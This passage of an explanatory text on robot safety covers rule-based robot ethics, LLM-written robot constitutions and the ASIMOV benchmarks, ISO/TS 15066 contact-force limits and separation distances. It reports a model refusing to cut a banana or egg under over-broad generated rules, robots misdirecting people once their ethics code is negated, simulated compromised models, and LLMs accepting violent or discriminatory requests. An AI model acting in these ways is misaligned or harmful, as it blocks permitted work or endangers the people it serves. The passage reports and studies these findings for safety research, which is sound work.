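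Vanderelst and Winfield then changed one line of code. When they replaced the human's score with the assistant's own, the assistant ignored the human and hurried to the rewarded button. When they put a minus sign in front of the human's score, the assistant did nothing while the human was making a mistake, but pointed to the wrong button if the human was going the right way.

The same change might take weeks in a messier system, where the programmers hadn't put all of the robot's ethics into one line. But a robot can't prevent harm unless it can predict what will harm people, and anyone who wants to cause harm needs the same predictions. A proof like the one by Dennis and colleagues doesn't remove the danger, because it applies only to the program they checked and not to a version with a changed line. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure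 server before they could operate. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse is a job for legislation.

Robots stood in for the people in these experiments, and they were very obedient. A real person may ignore a robot that points, or turn to see why it is pointing and trip.

### Leaving the rules in English

In the 2020s, engineers found another answer to the complaint that Asimov's laws are in English. They kept the rules in English and used models that can interpret them. A language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, can read a rule and estimate whether an instruction breaks it. A vision-language model can do the same with a picture of the room.

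Google DeepMind's AutoRT, announced in January 2024, was an early example. It used AI models to generate tasks for a fleet of robots in office buildings, then screened the tasks against a written "robot constitution". The constitution began with rules modelled on Asimov's and also excluded tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. Over seven months the system collected about 77,000 trials from 52 physical robots. But its rules mostly kept the robots away from people, and a human supervisor stayed in sight with an off switch, so we can learn little from the trials about a robot whose job is to hand things to people. Sermanet and colleagues add that people had written the constitution by hand, which limited how many unusual dangers it could cover.

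*Semantic safety* means avoiding harm that depends on what things and situations mean. A robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, but it could do either without exceeding any limit on force or speed.

To measure this, they built a set of test questions called the ASIMOV benchmark. For some questions, they had an AI model add a danger to ordinary photographs of homes and offices, such as a chainsaw on the table or a small child beside the robot. For others, they used a national database of injuries from about 100 American hospitals, which includes cases like a 19-year-old who grabbed a hot flat iron. A third group came from science fiction and moral dilemmas. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, and the model must judge whether the instruction is undesirable. The score, which they call alignment, is the percentage of answers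 that match those of human judges, who labelled 1,140 of the instructions.

The same process produced constitutions. For each dangerous picture, the model wrote a rule that would have prevented the harm, such as never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. Software then merged thousands of rules into shorter lists. In a further step called "auto-amending", a model repeatedly looked for a case in which a rule gives a bad result and rewrote the rule to cover it.

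Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. They tested each one twice, first with the normal model and then with a simulated compromised model, for which they had reversed what counted as good and bad.

| Rules given to the model | Normal model | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amending | 81.5% | 54.0% |
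| 128 generated rules after ten rounds of amending | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The last row shows the best constitution overall. Its two scores average 84.3%, which Sermanet and colleagues give as their top result. For a normal model, the rules made little difference. With about 1,140 labelled answers, chance could move a score by about two points, so the Three Laws may not have helped at all. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, almost as much as the best one, which is about 298,000 characters long, the length of a short novel. Most of the judgement must have come from the model's own training. On the hospital questions alone, the Three Laws slightly lowered Gemini's score but slightly raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

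Detailed rules mattered much more when the model was compromised. A model with reversed values would interpret "be good" differently, but it would still understand "Do not exit the fenced area" the same way. The table somewhat overstates this benefit, because the researchers asked the model without rules whether the instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. Amending rules could also make them less effective, as Asimov's laws did worse in both tests after ten rounds of amendment.

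Some of the mistakes were ones no sensible person would make. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues regard this as a moral judgement on which people differ. Another generated rule forbade the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision, so an unsupervised robot couldn't bring tea from the kitchen if the door was shut.

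These scores come from models answering questions about text and pictures, so they don't measure what a robot does. The live demonstration took place over a video call. Sermanet and colleagues also proposed a physically separate "safety brain" that would check every command before it reached the robot's body. They didn't build it, but they tested the checking step alone on pictures of seven dangerous driving situations. The model caught the bad command in five of the seven without rules or special prompting, and in all seven with the best constitutions. This is encouraging, but seven cases are very few.

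### Tests with pictures, video and newer models

Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) made the next version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, a harder test in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They again started from hospital reports, but added short videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous, and limits that depend on the robot's body. For example, a robot might have instructions to use both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms and to lift nothing heavier. The model is given a picture and has to point to the objects it may lift. The benchmark has 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 pictures with such limits.

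The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They were weaker at judging how a proposed action would change the danger, with a best score of 74%. They were also worse at recognizing risks in video than in text, by 27% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

The robot also has to act in time. Jindal and colleagues asked the models to identify the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human judges by an average of 0.75 seconds, which is longer than a toddler can take to pull a cup off a table.

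The models had the most trouble with the limits on the robot's own body, which each model broke in between 38.6% and 75% of cases. The shape and type of the gripper caused the most mistakes. A model may identify a glass jug as fragile but fail to predict that it will rotate and spill in a simple clamp. Training helped a good deal. After further training that included just 200 examples, a Gemini robotics model had the lowest violation rate. Smaller, faster models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem because a robot often needs a small model that can run on board and answer quickly.

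AI models had generated all the pictures and videos, and no robot moved in any of these tests. Much the same is probably true of many rival benchmarks. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), one of the newest, cites others that test whether models can inspect a home for hazards or handle hazardous instructions.

The newest results from Google are much better. Gemini Robotics ER 2, released on 30 July 2026, is a planner that watches the room, talks to people and decides on the next step, which a separate model turns into movement. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe it as Google's safest model and report that it halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. The test used a real robot, but the announcement doesn't give the number of trials.

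*Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells customer-service AI, reproduces the figures from Google's safety chart. ER 2 scored 97.9% on following safety instructions and 93.0% on noticing people within a metre. The version Google released in April scored 47.2% and 51.1%. Google built the April model specially for robots, but it did worse on both tests than general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a recent release date is not good evidence that a robot's model is safe.

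The score of 93.0%, though good for an AI benchmark, is poor for a safety device. If someone comes within a metre of the robot 50 times a day, an error rate of 7% would mean three or four mistakes a day, although some might be needless stops. Utomo also notes that the version for live video accepts only one picture per second. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than a metre in that time.

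A robot can also fail to carry out a good plan. The planner, ER 2, scored 74.0% when a person at remote controls carried out its instructions, but 60.0% when it directed a real robot. Even if the planner follows a rule about keeping the cup upright, the robot can still spill the tea if its fingers don't hold the cup steady.

Google has introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, for planners that direct a robot. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests whether the planner refuses tasks that break the robot's limits, triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, holds back tasks the robot probably can't do, and asks for help when an instruction is ambiguous. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents this as a way to deal with real-world uncertainty. Asking for help seems especially useful. A robot that finds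 the woman asleep could ask her daughter where to put the tea, which neither the First Law nor a limit on force would lead it to do.

Google doesn't treat any of this as a guarantee. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, in healthcare or anywhere else that a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or damage to property. Carrying hot tea to a frail woman seems to fit that description. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that an earlier model's ability to detect people and stop is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

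### Harm that a safety rule may miss

The benchmarks mostly cover physical injuries such as burns, cuts and falls. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), by Andrew Hundt and colleagues, examines other kinds of harm. The researchers gave several highly rated language models decisions a robot might face, such as how close to stand to someone, whom to trust in a security task and whom to rescue. The answers depended on who the person was. For example, a model labelled "mute" people as untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people. When the researchers let requests take any form, models also accepted dangerous, violent or unlawful ones, including requests to take away people's mobility aids.

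The study tested text answers rather than a robot's actions, and newer models may well do better. Still, it reveals a problem with rules like Asimov's, which protect "a human being" and are written as if the robot treats all human beings alike. A robot could be slower to help some people without ever injuring anyone. It could also take a walking frame from beside a chair without touching the owner, who may then fall when she next gets up. A constitution could include a rule against each of these things, but only if someone thought of it.

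### Meaning without guarantees

A perfect limit on force wouldn't stop a robot from slowly and gently handing a toddler a bottle of bleach. A written rule might, if the model recognises both the bottle and the child. Preventing this kind of harm seems to require some way of representing what things mean.

Sermanet and colleagues also make a case for written rules that doesn't depend on test scores. People can read the rules, argue about them and change them to suit the setting. A factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, but a hospital robot that did this would be useless. A model that refuses an instruction can also cite the rule it applied, so its owner can see why it refused. But this works only if the text is short enough to read, and 298,000 characters is too long for people to review before using a robot at home. A constitution of 32 rules and about 12,500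 characters seems a much better choice, since it averaged 82.3%, just two points below the best one.

However, models do not always follow these rules. A score of 97.9% means that the model failed about one safety instruction in fifty, and the test included only questions that somebody had thought to ask. Failures may also happen together, because robots with the same model will tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. If the model failed to recognise children in Halloween costumes, it would fail in every house on the same evening. Kuipers observes that identical robots could share the trust that one of them has earned, or lose it together. People can also sometimes get round written rules on purpose.

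Kuipers argues that no simple fixed set of rules, whether Asimov's or the Ten Commandments, adequately guides people or robots. He proposes that robots learn as children do, from feedback and reflection, and keep simple rules for emergencies that leave no time to think. He may be right about morality, but his proposal makes safety harder to assure. If a robot revises its own rules after a year in someone's home, its earlier tests did not cover the new rules. Kuipers partly anticipates this problem when he says that people should be very cautious about how much power they give to a machine that learns from its mistakes.

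Sermanet and colleagues accept that constitutions aren't enough by themselves, and Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes that the others may cover. Rules about meaning belong near the top of the stack. If the planner wrongly classifies the armchair as empty and the robot swings its arm across it, the rule against hurting people has already failed. How badly the woman is hurt then depends on the arm's speed and the mass behind it.

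## Limiting the force of contact

A robot that works within arm's reach of people will eventually bump into one of them. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but the force and pressure must stay below fixed limits to keep the contact mild. These limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that ISO published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The specification also describes three other methods, which rely on stopping the robot, keeping it at a distance or having a person guide it by hand.

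### How much force is too much

The pressure limits are based on a study at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers slowly pressed an aluminium block against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body, from the forehead to the calf. The block had a face 14 millimetres square, and a film on it measured the pressure. Each volunteer stopped the test when the pressure became slightly painful.

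The force limits, by contrast, come from a survey of published data, according to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, who call them preliminary. An institute of the German accident insurers had searched the literature to set the first such limits, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*.

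A contact within the pressure limits of ISO/TS 15066 can still hurt a little, although the specification nominally allows nothing worse than the onset of pain. The limit for each place on the body is the 75th percentile of volunteers' pain thresholds, so three quarters of them had already felt slight pain at a lower pressure.

A collision usually starts with a short blow, in which the force rises sharply and drops again. If the robot then keeps pushing, a longer and steadier force follows. People tolerate a short force better than a long one, so ISO doubles the limits for contacts of less than half a second, except on the skull, forehead and face. For a hand, the limit is 280 newtons (N) during the first half second and 140 N, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, after that.

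### From a force to a speed

A robot can't measure the force of a collision before it happens, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues give the full calculation. They model the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k.

1. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. Momentum stays constant, so that speed is v × m_R / (m_R + m_H).
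2. At that moment the spring is at its shortest and the force at its greatest. The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had at the start. The difference, ½ × v² × m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H), is in the spring.
3. A spring that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F² / 2k. Putting the force limit F_max in place of F, and setting the two energies equal, gives the highest permitted speed:

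v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

ISO's derivation assumes that the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before the two can separate.

Suppose the tea robot, parked beside the armchair, reaches out and hits the woman's forearm with an arm that has an effective mass of 8 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces ISO's figures for every body region. For the forearm, it gives a sustained force limit of 160 N, a stiffness of 40 N per millimetre and a mass of 2 kg. The limit for a brief blow is twice that for sustained contact, or 320 N. The stiffness, k, is 40,000 N per metre, whose square root is 200. The permitted speed is therefore (320 / 200) × √(1/8 + 1/2), or about 1.26 metres per second,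 an ordinary walking pace. A blow at that speed compresses the flesh by 8 millimetres.

If her forearm is lying on the arm of the chair, it can't recoil. Engineers call this a clamped contact and model it by setting m_H to infinity, so 1/m_H drops out. The same 320 N limit then allows only about 0.57 m/s. If the robot might keep pushing, the sustained limit of 160 N applies, and the permitted speed falls to about 0.28 m/s.

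The same sums for other parts of the body, again with an 8 kg arm, give very different speeds:

| Body region | Sustained force limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed if free to recoil, brief contact | Speed if clamped, sustained limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.69 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.26 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
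| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.37 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| Lower leg | 130 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.39 m/s | 0.19 m/s |

A robot that can't detect which part of a person it might hit has to move slowly enough to be safe if it hits the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated that a Panda, a light research arm, could then move at 0.15 m/s if nobody's head could get trapped, and at 0.10 m/s otherwise. If the robot could detect that it might hit only a hand, and that the hand was free to move, it could move at about 2 m/s. At 0.10 m/s the tea robot would need six seconds to reach 60 centimetres, which is slow but perhaps acceptable for its task.

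It is not always clear which speed applies, for example when a robot traps a hand against a table for an instant and then backs off. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines sustained contact in two ways. One definition requires only that the body part can't move away, and the other also requires the force to last. A hand trapped for a tenth of a second meets only the first. They list five ways to assess such a contact. Treating the hand as free to recoil gives a speed of 1.37 m/s, while treating it as clamped, with the same limit for brief contact, gives 0.36 m/s. Zanella and colleagues recommend the clamped formula with the sustained limit wherever a person could get trapped. That seems right for the woman in the armchair, who has a cushion or a wooden frame behind most of her body.

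### The mass behind the blow

*Effective mass* is the mass that a robot or body part brings to a collision at a given point and in a given direction. It is often quite different from the mass shown on a scale. If someone pushes a 30 kg door at its outer edge, it resists like a 10 kg object, because the parts near the hinges hardly move. If they push the same edge straight towards the hinges, the door doesn't move.

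ISO/TS 15066 offers a simple estimate for robots: half the mass of all the moving parts, plus the load. An arm with 14 kg of moving parts that carries a 1 kg tray comes out at 14/2 + 1 = 8 kg, the figure in the example. This estimate ignores the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. A more exact formula includes both:

1/m_R = uᵀ J H⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of the impact, the matrix H describes how the mass of the arm in its current posture resists the turning of each joint, and the matrix J relates the turning of the joints to the movement of the contact point.

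Zanella and colleagues compared the two methods for the Panda in many postures and directions. On average the simple estimate was too cautious, giving a permitted speed that was 57% of the exact figure for a blow to the chest and 90% for a blow to the hand. But in some postures the true effective mass is larger than the estimate, so the permitted speed is too high. This can happen when an arm is almost straight and strikes along its own length, like the door pushed towards its hinges. If the tea robot's arm had a true effective mass of 16 kg, it would hit a clamped forearm at 0.57 m/s with about 450 N instead of 320 N.

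Even the simple estimate requires data that buyers may not have. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial arms and found reliable manufacturer figures for joint masses for only one, the UR10e.

The masses ISO uses for parts of the body are also estimates. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 9.8 kg, but ISO uses 75 kg, the weight of a whole person, because someone who is standing can't pull a leg out of the way.

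When the body part is light and free to move, the robot's mass has little effect on the speed the formula allows. A humanoid that brought a full 90 kg to the collision could hit a free forearm at 1.14 m/s, only slightly slower than the 8 kg arm could, because the impact knocks the forearm aside before the force can build up. But the humanoid would still have nearly all of its energy, and Zanella and colleagues warn that this energy can throw the person's body about after the first impact. Against a clamped forearm, the same humanoid would have to stay below 0.17 m/s, even under the more generous limit for brief contact.

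### Lighter, softer and slower to hurt

Designers can raise an arm's permitted speed by changing almost any quantity in the formula. The most direct way is to make the arm lighter. Halving the effective mass from 8 kg to 4 kg raises the permitted speed against a clamped forearm from 0.57 to 0.80 m/s. An arm with more joints than it needs can also reach the same point in several postures, and its software can choose one with a low effective mass in the direction of a likely collision.

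Padding acts as a second spring in front of the flesh. A pad as stiff as the forearm halves the combined stiffness, which raises the permitted speed by about 40%. Doubling the speed would require a pad more than 24 millimetres thick, because it would have to compress by that much under the full 320 N. A thin rubber skin helps much less. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares two commercial arms with and without soft covers. With the covers on, the standard's formula predicted the forces better once the researchers included the give of the cover.

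A small motor that turns a hundred times for each turn of the joint adds ten thousand times its own inertia to the arm, so even a light arm can hit hard. A spring inside the joint, between the motor and the arm, keeps most of that inertia out of the first instant of a collision. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi describe several such designs, including joints that can change their stiffness. But a springy arm is harder to hold steady, which matters if it is carrying a full cup.

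They propose getting a similar effect with software. Their controller drives the motors so that the arm responds to a push as though it were lighter than it is, and in simulations of two arms this allowed higher speeds within ISO's limits. A real arm would have very little time to do this. In the forearm example, the force peaks about 10 milliseconds after first contact, so a controller that takes 20 milliseconds to respond would not reduce the peak.

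The same problem affects contact detection, in which the robot notices a collision and stops or backs away. This may happen too late to soften the first blow, but it prevents the long push that makes a trapped hand so dangerous. A common method is to measure the torque, or turning force, in each joint. For the study in *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops*, researchers set a maximum of 25 newton-metres on an arm that reached 0.8 metres towards the participants. Dividing the torque by the reach gives a force of about 31 N, well under the limit of 65 N for the face. That is reassuring for a slow push, but the peak force of a fast blow could be higher because it also depends on the arm's speed and mass.

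Rounded edges and smooth covers spread the force over a larger area of skin. This reduces the pressure, for which ISO has separate limits.

### When the robot picks up a fork

A contact has to stay within both limits, and for a small contact area the pressure limit is the stricter one. On the face, ISO allows 65 N of force and 110 N per square centimetre of pressure. If the tea robot is also carrying a cake fork with three tines, each with a tip of about one square millimetre, the total contact area is 0.03 square centimetres. The pressure limit then allows only 3.3 N, about a twentieth of the 65 N allowed for a blunt surface. The permitted speed falls in the same proportion, from 14 centimetres per second to about 7 millimetres per second, even though the arm has light links and round edges.

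This calculation is only an illustration, because the limits don't apply to forks. According to Kirschner and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 covers only blunt contact and tells users to avoid sharp contact in all cases. The German Aerospace Center's tests with screwdrivers and knives showed why. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, add that engineers can't easily use thresholds from blunt impacts for edges and points, and they have begun to collect injury data on stand-ins for the human hand. For now, it is sensible to cover the tool or turn it away from people, and the tea robot could bring the fork on a plate.

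Pressure doesn't fully explain pain, either. In *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026) pressed blocks of three sizes against the arms and hands of 11 men. The middle block needed the most force to hurt at all six places tested, though the largest should have needed the most if pain depended only on pressure. Just above the elbow, the small block hurt at 20 N on average, the middle one at 64 N and the large one at 32 N. When the researchers numbed the skin, the large block needed 77 N, so much of the pain from it must come from the skin rather than the muscle underneath. They don't yet know why the middle block differs. The group was small, and an operator raised the force by turning a crank, but the result suggests that a bigger contact surface isn't always gentler.

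### The 2025 revision

In February 2025, after nearly eight years of work, ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition incorporates the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). Zanella and colleagues report that the contact limits were moved into an annex unchanged. Criticisms of the old limits therefore also apply to the new edition.

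The fork also shows why ISO now calls only applications collaborative. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) defines an application as the gripper or tool, the intended use, the program and the objects the robot handles. Nelson Shea led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066 and works for Universal Robots, which makes robot arms. By this definition, an arm assessed for handing over sponges needs a new assessment before it hands over forks.

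The new edition also makes explicit much that the old one only implied. It requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists two new classes of robot, with a test for the maximum force that arms in the first class can exert. Nelson Shea expected ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027, and expected every manufacturer to have gaps in compliance to fix before then.

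None of this strictly covers the tea robot. ISO (2025) excludes service robots, household products, healthcare and any place open to the public from the part of the standard on applications. It also excludes the hazards of a robot on a mobile base. The designer of a home robot can still use the limits, and ANSI notes that the principles can be applied to other robots. But the limits are based on healthy adults, so a maker who uses them for a home with children or frail people needs a separate reason to think they are low enough.

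### Pain, injury and the newer experiments

ISO chose pain as its criterion partly because there were no accurate figures for mild injury, and injuring volunteers to get them raises ethical problems (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019, *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*). Pain starts at a lower force than injury, so a limit based on pain ought to prevent both.

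Their own results support this. They pressed a block the same size as the Mainz one against 90 men, three times at each of 15 places, and photographed the skin every time. Most of the marks were dents or redness. There were four scratches, and nobody reported a mark that lasted until the next day. The men had also put up with more than the faintest pain, since the researchers had told them to stop when it reached about half the worst pain of shutting a toe in a door.

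Behrens, Pliske and Piatek later tested directly whether the existing pain limits protect against impact injuries. They used a pendulum to strike 22 volunteers at four places on the hand and arm, increasing the force over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. They concluded that the limits give suitable protection, though not at every place they tested.

The opposite complaint is that pain limits make robots needlessly slow. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that blunt injury begins at about three times the force at which pain begins, and they call for wider discussion of whether standards should allow more than slight pain. Permitted speed is proportional to permitted force, so setting the limits at the onset of injury would let robots move about three times as fast. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often robots hit people. A worker might accept one painful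 knock a year in exchange for a much faster machine, but probably not one every hour.

Newer experiments have tested real blows as well as slow pressing. Behrens and colleagues tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, using a hand-cranked press for sustained contact and a pendulum for impacts. With blunt surfaces, people tolerated on average 1.8 times as much force in a blow as in a slow squeeze, so ISO's factor of two is about right overall. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the place, and where it is lowest, a doubled limit is far too high.

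Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a 13 kg pendulum at 37 young men, starting at 0.8 m/s and going up in small steps until it hurt. They used a broad cylinder and a wedge with a narrow rounded edge. Both groups proposed limits at the same percentile that ISO uses:

| Body part | ISO limit for a brief blow | Han and colleagues, cylinder | Han and colleagues, wedge | Behrens and colleagues, 30 mm foam disc |
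|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 N | 272 N | 168 N | 115 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 311 N | 255 N | 204 N |

All of the measured values are below ISO's. They differ partly because Behrens and colleagues strapped the body part in place and tested both women and men, whereas Han and colleagues let the limb recoil and tested only men. For the forearm muscle, Behrens and colleagues propose limits of 100 N for sustained contact and 170 N for a blow, compared with ISO's 160 N and 320 N. Under these limits, the tea robot's permitted speed against a free forearm drops from 1.26 to 0.67 m/s. For a blow to the palm, however, they propose 330 N, which is more than ISO allows.

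A blow at ISO's 300 N limit for the upper arm would therefore cause most people more than slight pain. It probably wouldn't injure them, since three times 115 N is 345 N, which is above the limit, but this margin is small and depends on a rough factor of three.

The averages also hide differences between people. Behrens and colleagues found that men tolerated more force than women at many places on the body, and they calculated their limits for a workforce that is 70% male. Their limit for slowly squeezing the forearm near the wrist is about 100 N, but their formula gives about 110 N for a group of men and 75 N for a group of women. A robot for one particular woman should use the 75 N limit, or perhaps a lower one.

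A more serious problem is that the pressure limits may be based on faulty measurements. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with a control group of 11 people, and the Mainz pressures were on average nearly three times as high as theirs. On the abdomen, the Mainz figure was 335 N per square centimetre and the control group's was 49. Yet the two laboratories mostly agreed about the forces, according to DGUV's *Human-robot collaboration*. The Mainz group reported a force of only 36 N on the abdomen, which could produce a pressure of 335 N per square centimetre only if nearly all of it went through about a tenth of a square centimetre of soft belly. Park and colleagues also measured pressures much closer to the control group's. It seems most likely that the Mainz researchers made an error in measuring or processing the pressures, though Behrens and colleagues admit that they too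 had to estimate the pressure at the edges of the block. If the Mainz figures are wrong, the pressure limits are too lax, and people depend on those limits most when the contact area is small.

Even with better numbers, a push within the limits could still knock someone over, because the limits are meant to protect the flesh where contact occurs. A standing adult who weighs 70 kg, with heels 10 cm behind the centre of gravity, will start to tip backwards under a steady push of about 53 N at a height of 1.3 m. ISO allows a sustained push of 140 N on the chest. Most people would step back, but someone with a coffee table behind them might fall.

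Another gap is contact that is meant to last, such as guiding a person or carrying something together. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standards assess collisions and give little guidance on this kind of contact, in which repeated loads can strain muscles and joints. A robot that helped the woman out of her armchair would hold her for perhaps ten seconds, and it could stay within every force limit while pulling her shoulder in a direction the joint doesn't move.

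## Keeping distance and stopping in time

Limits on contact force suit a robot that is light and slow enough to bump into people without injuring them. With a faster or heavier machine, engineers try to stop the dangerous movement before anyone can reach it. A fence keeps people away without any electronics, but once somebody opens the gate, they are safe only if the robot stops before they get to it.

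### Detect, decide, react

A gate switch, a light curtain, a laser scanner and an emergency-stop button all start the same chain of three steps:

1. Detect. A light curtain is a row of invisible beams between two posts, and an arm or leg that blocks a beam triggers it. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to whatever it hits. With an emergency stop, the detector is the person who presses the button.
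2. Decide. A safety controller, which is a computer designed to catch its own faults, receives the signal and determines whether the robot must stop.
3. React. In a typical machine, the controller opens two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches in the power supply. The motors lose power and the brakes hold the arm still.

An emergency stop works only if someone notices the danger and can reach the button, so the standards treat it as a supplement to other safeguards. They also forbid the machine to restart by itself after a stop, so someone has to clear the area and reset it by hand. Even a manual reset can fail to protect people, because a light curtain at the edge of a cell can't detect a person who is already inside. The employee killed in 2018 had asked the operator to restart the line while still in the robot cell.

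Engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to halt the machine and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also uses the motors to halt the machine but leaves the power on. As *Physical AI* (2026) explains, the standard for electrical equipment on machines generally requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. The standard allows an exception if keeping the power on prevents further hazards and something checks that the machine stays still.

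### How far away is far enough

A person keeps walking while the chain does its work, so the detector has to be some distance from the danger. The standard ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance as

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives fixed values of 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking body and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm. T is the time from detection until the dangerous movement ends. C allows for how far a hand can reach through a light curtain before it blocks a beam. For a curtain that can detect objects as narrow as d millimetres, C is 8 × (d − 14), so a curtain that can detect objects as narrow as 30 millimetres needs an extra 128 millimetres of distance.

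If a robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1,600 mm per second covers 480 mm while it stops, so the curtain must be at least 480 mm plus C away. If stopping takes 1.1 seconds, the minimum distance is 1,760 mm plus C. A faster sensor helps little when most of T is the machine's own stopping time.

The formula originally suited machines that stay in one place. The 2024 edition splits C into two terms, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that the calculation must now also include any movement of the danger point towards the person after detection. BSI (2024), the British standards body, lists another addition, a distance for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction, as is usual in a living room.

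### When the robot is moving too

Under *speed and separation monitoring*, a robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch while it is still moving dangerously. The required distance is no longer fixed, because it depends on how fast both of them are moving. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives ISO's formula for it:

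Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- Sh is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes.
- Sr is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake.
- Ss is how far it travels while braking.
- C is again the allowance for reaching past the sensor.
- Zd and Zr are margins for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic numbers for a UR5, a small industrial arm. The arm moves towards the person at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 seconds and stops in another 0.15. The researchers assumed that a person would approach at no more than 0.8 m/s in such a small workspace. Before the arm stops, the person covers 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.18 m. The arm covers 0.02 m before it brakes and, if it slows evenly, about 0.02 m more. C adds 0.08 m and the two margins add 0.04 m, for a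 total of about 35 cm. Over half of that distance depends on the assumed approach speed. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the total rises to 53 cm.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement that uses a laser scanner with two zones. The arm runs at full speed when a person is beyond the outer boundary d₁ and stops when they are inside the inner boundary d₀. When the person is between the boundaries, at distance d from the arm, its speed is the full speed multiplied by (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀). If the boundaries are at 1 m and 2 m, the arm runs at half speed when someone is 1.5 m away.

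An overly cautious robot stops when it doesn't need to, which delays the work and gives people a reason to bypass the safeguard. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) attribute some of these stops to the assumption that a person keeps walking at a constant speed. Somebody slowing down to stand at a workbench is less of a concern than somebody speeding up, so their software also uses the person's acceleration. Tracking where workers actually go and redrawing the zones to fit can also reduce needless stops.

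In 2025, ISO moved the separation formulas into a mandatory annex of its industrial robot standard and tied them more closely to equipment reliability, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026). The tea robot could use the formulas for most of the way across the room. To hand over the cup, though, it must come closer than any separation distance allows, and from there the woman's safety depends on the limits on speed and force.

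### Grading the reliability of a stop

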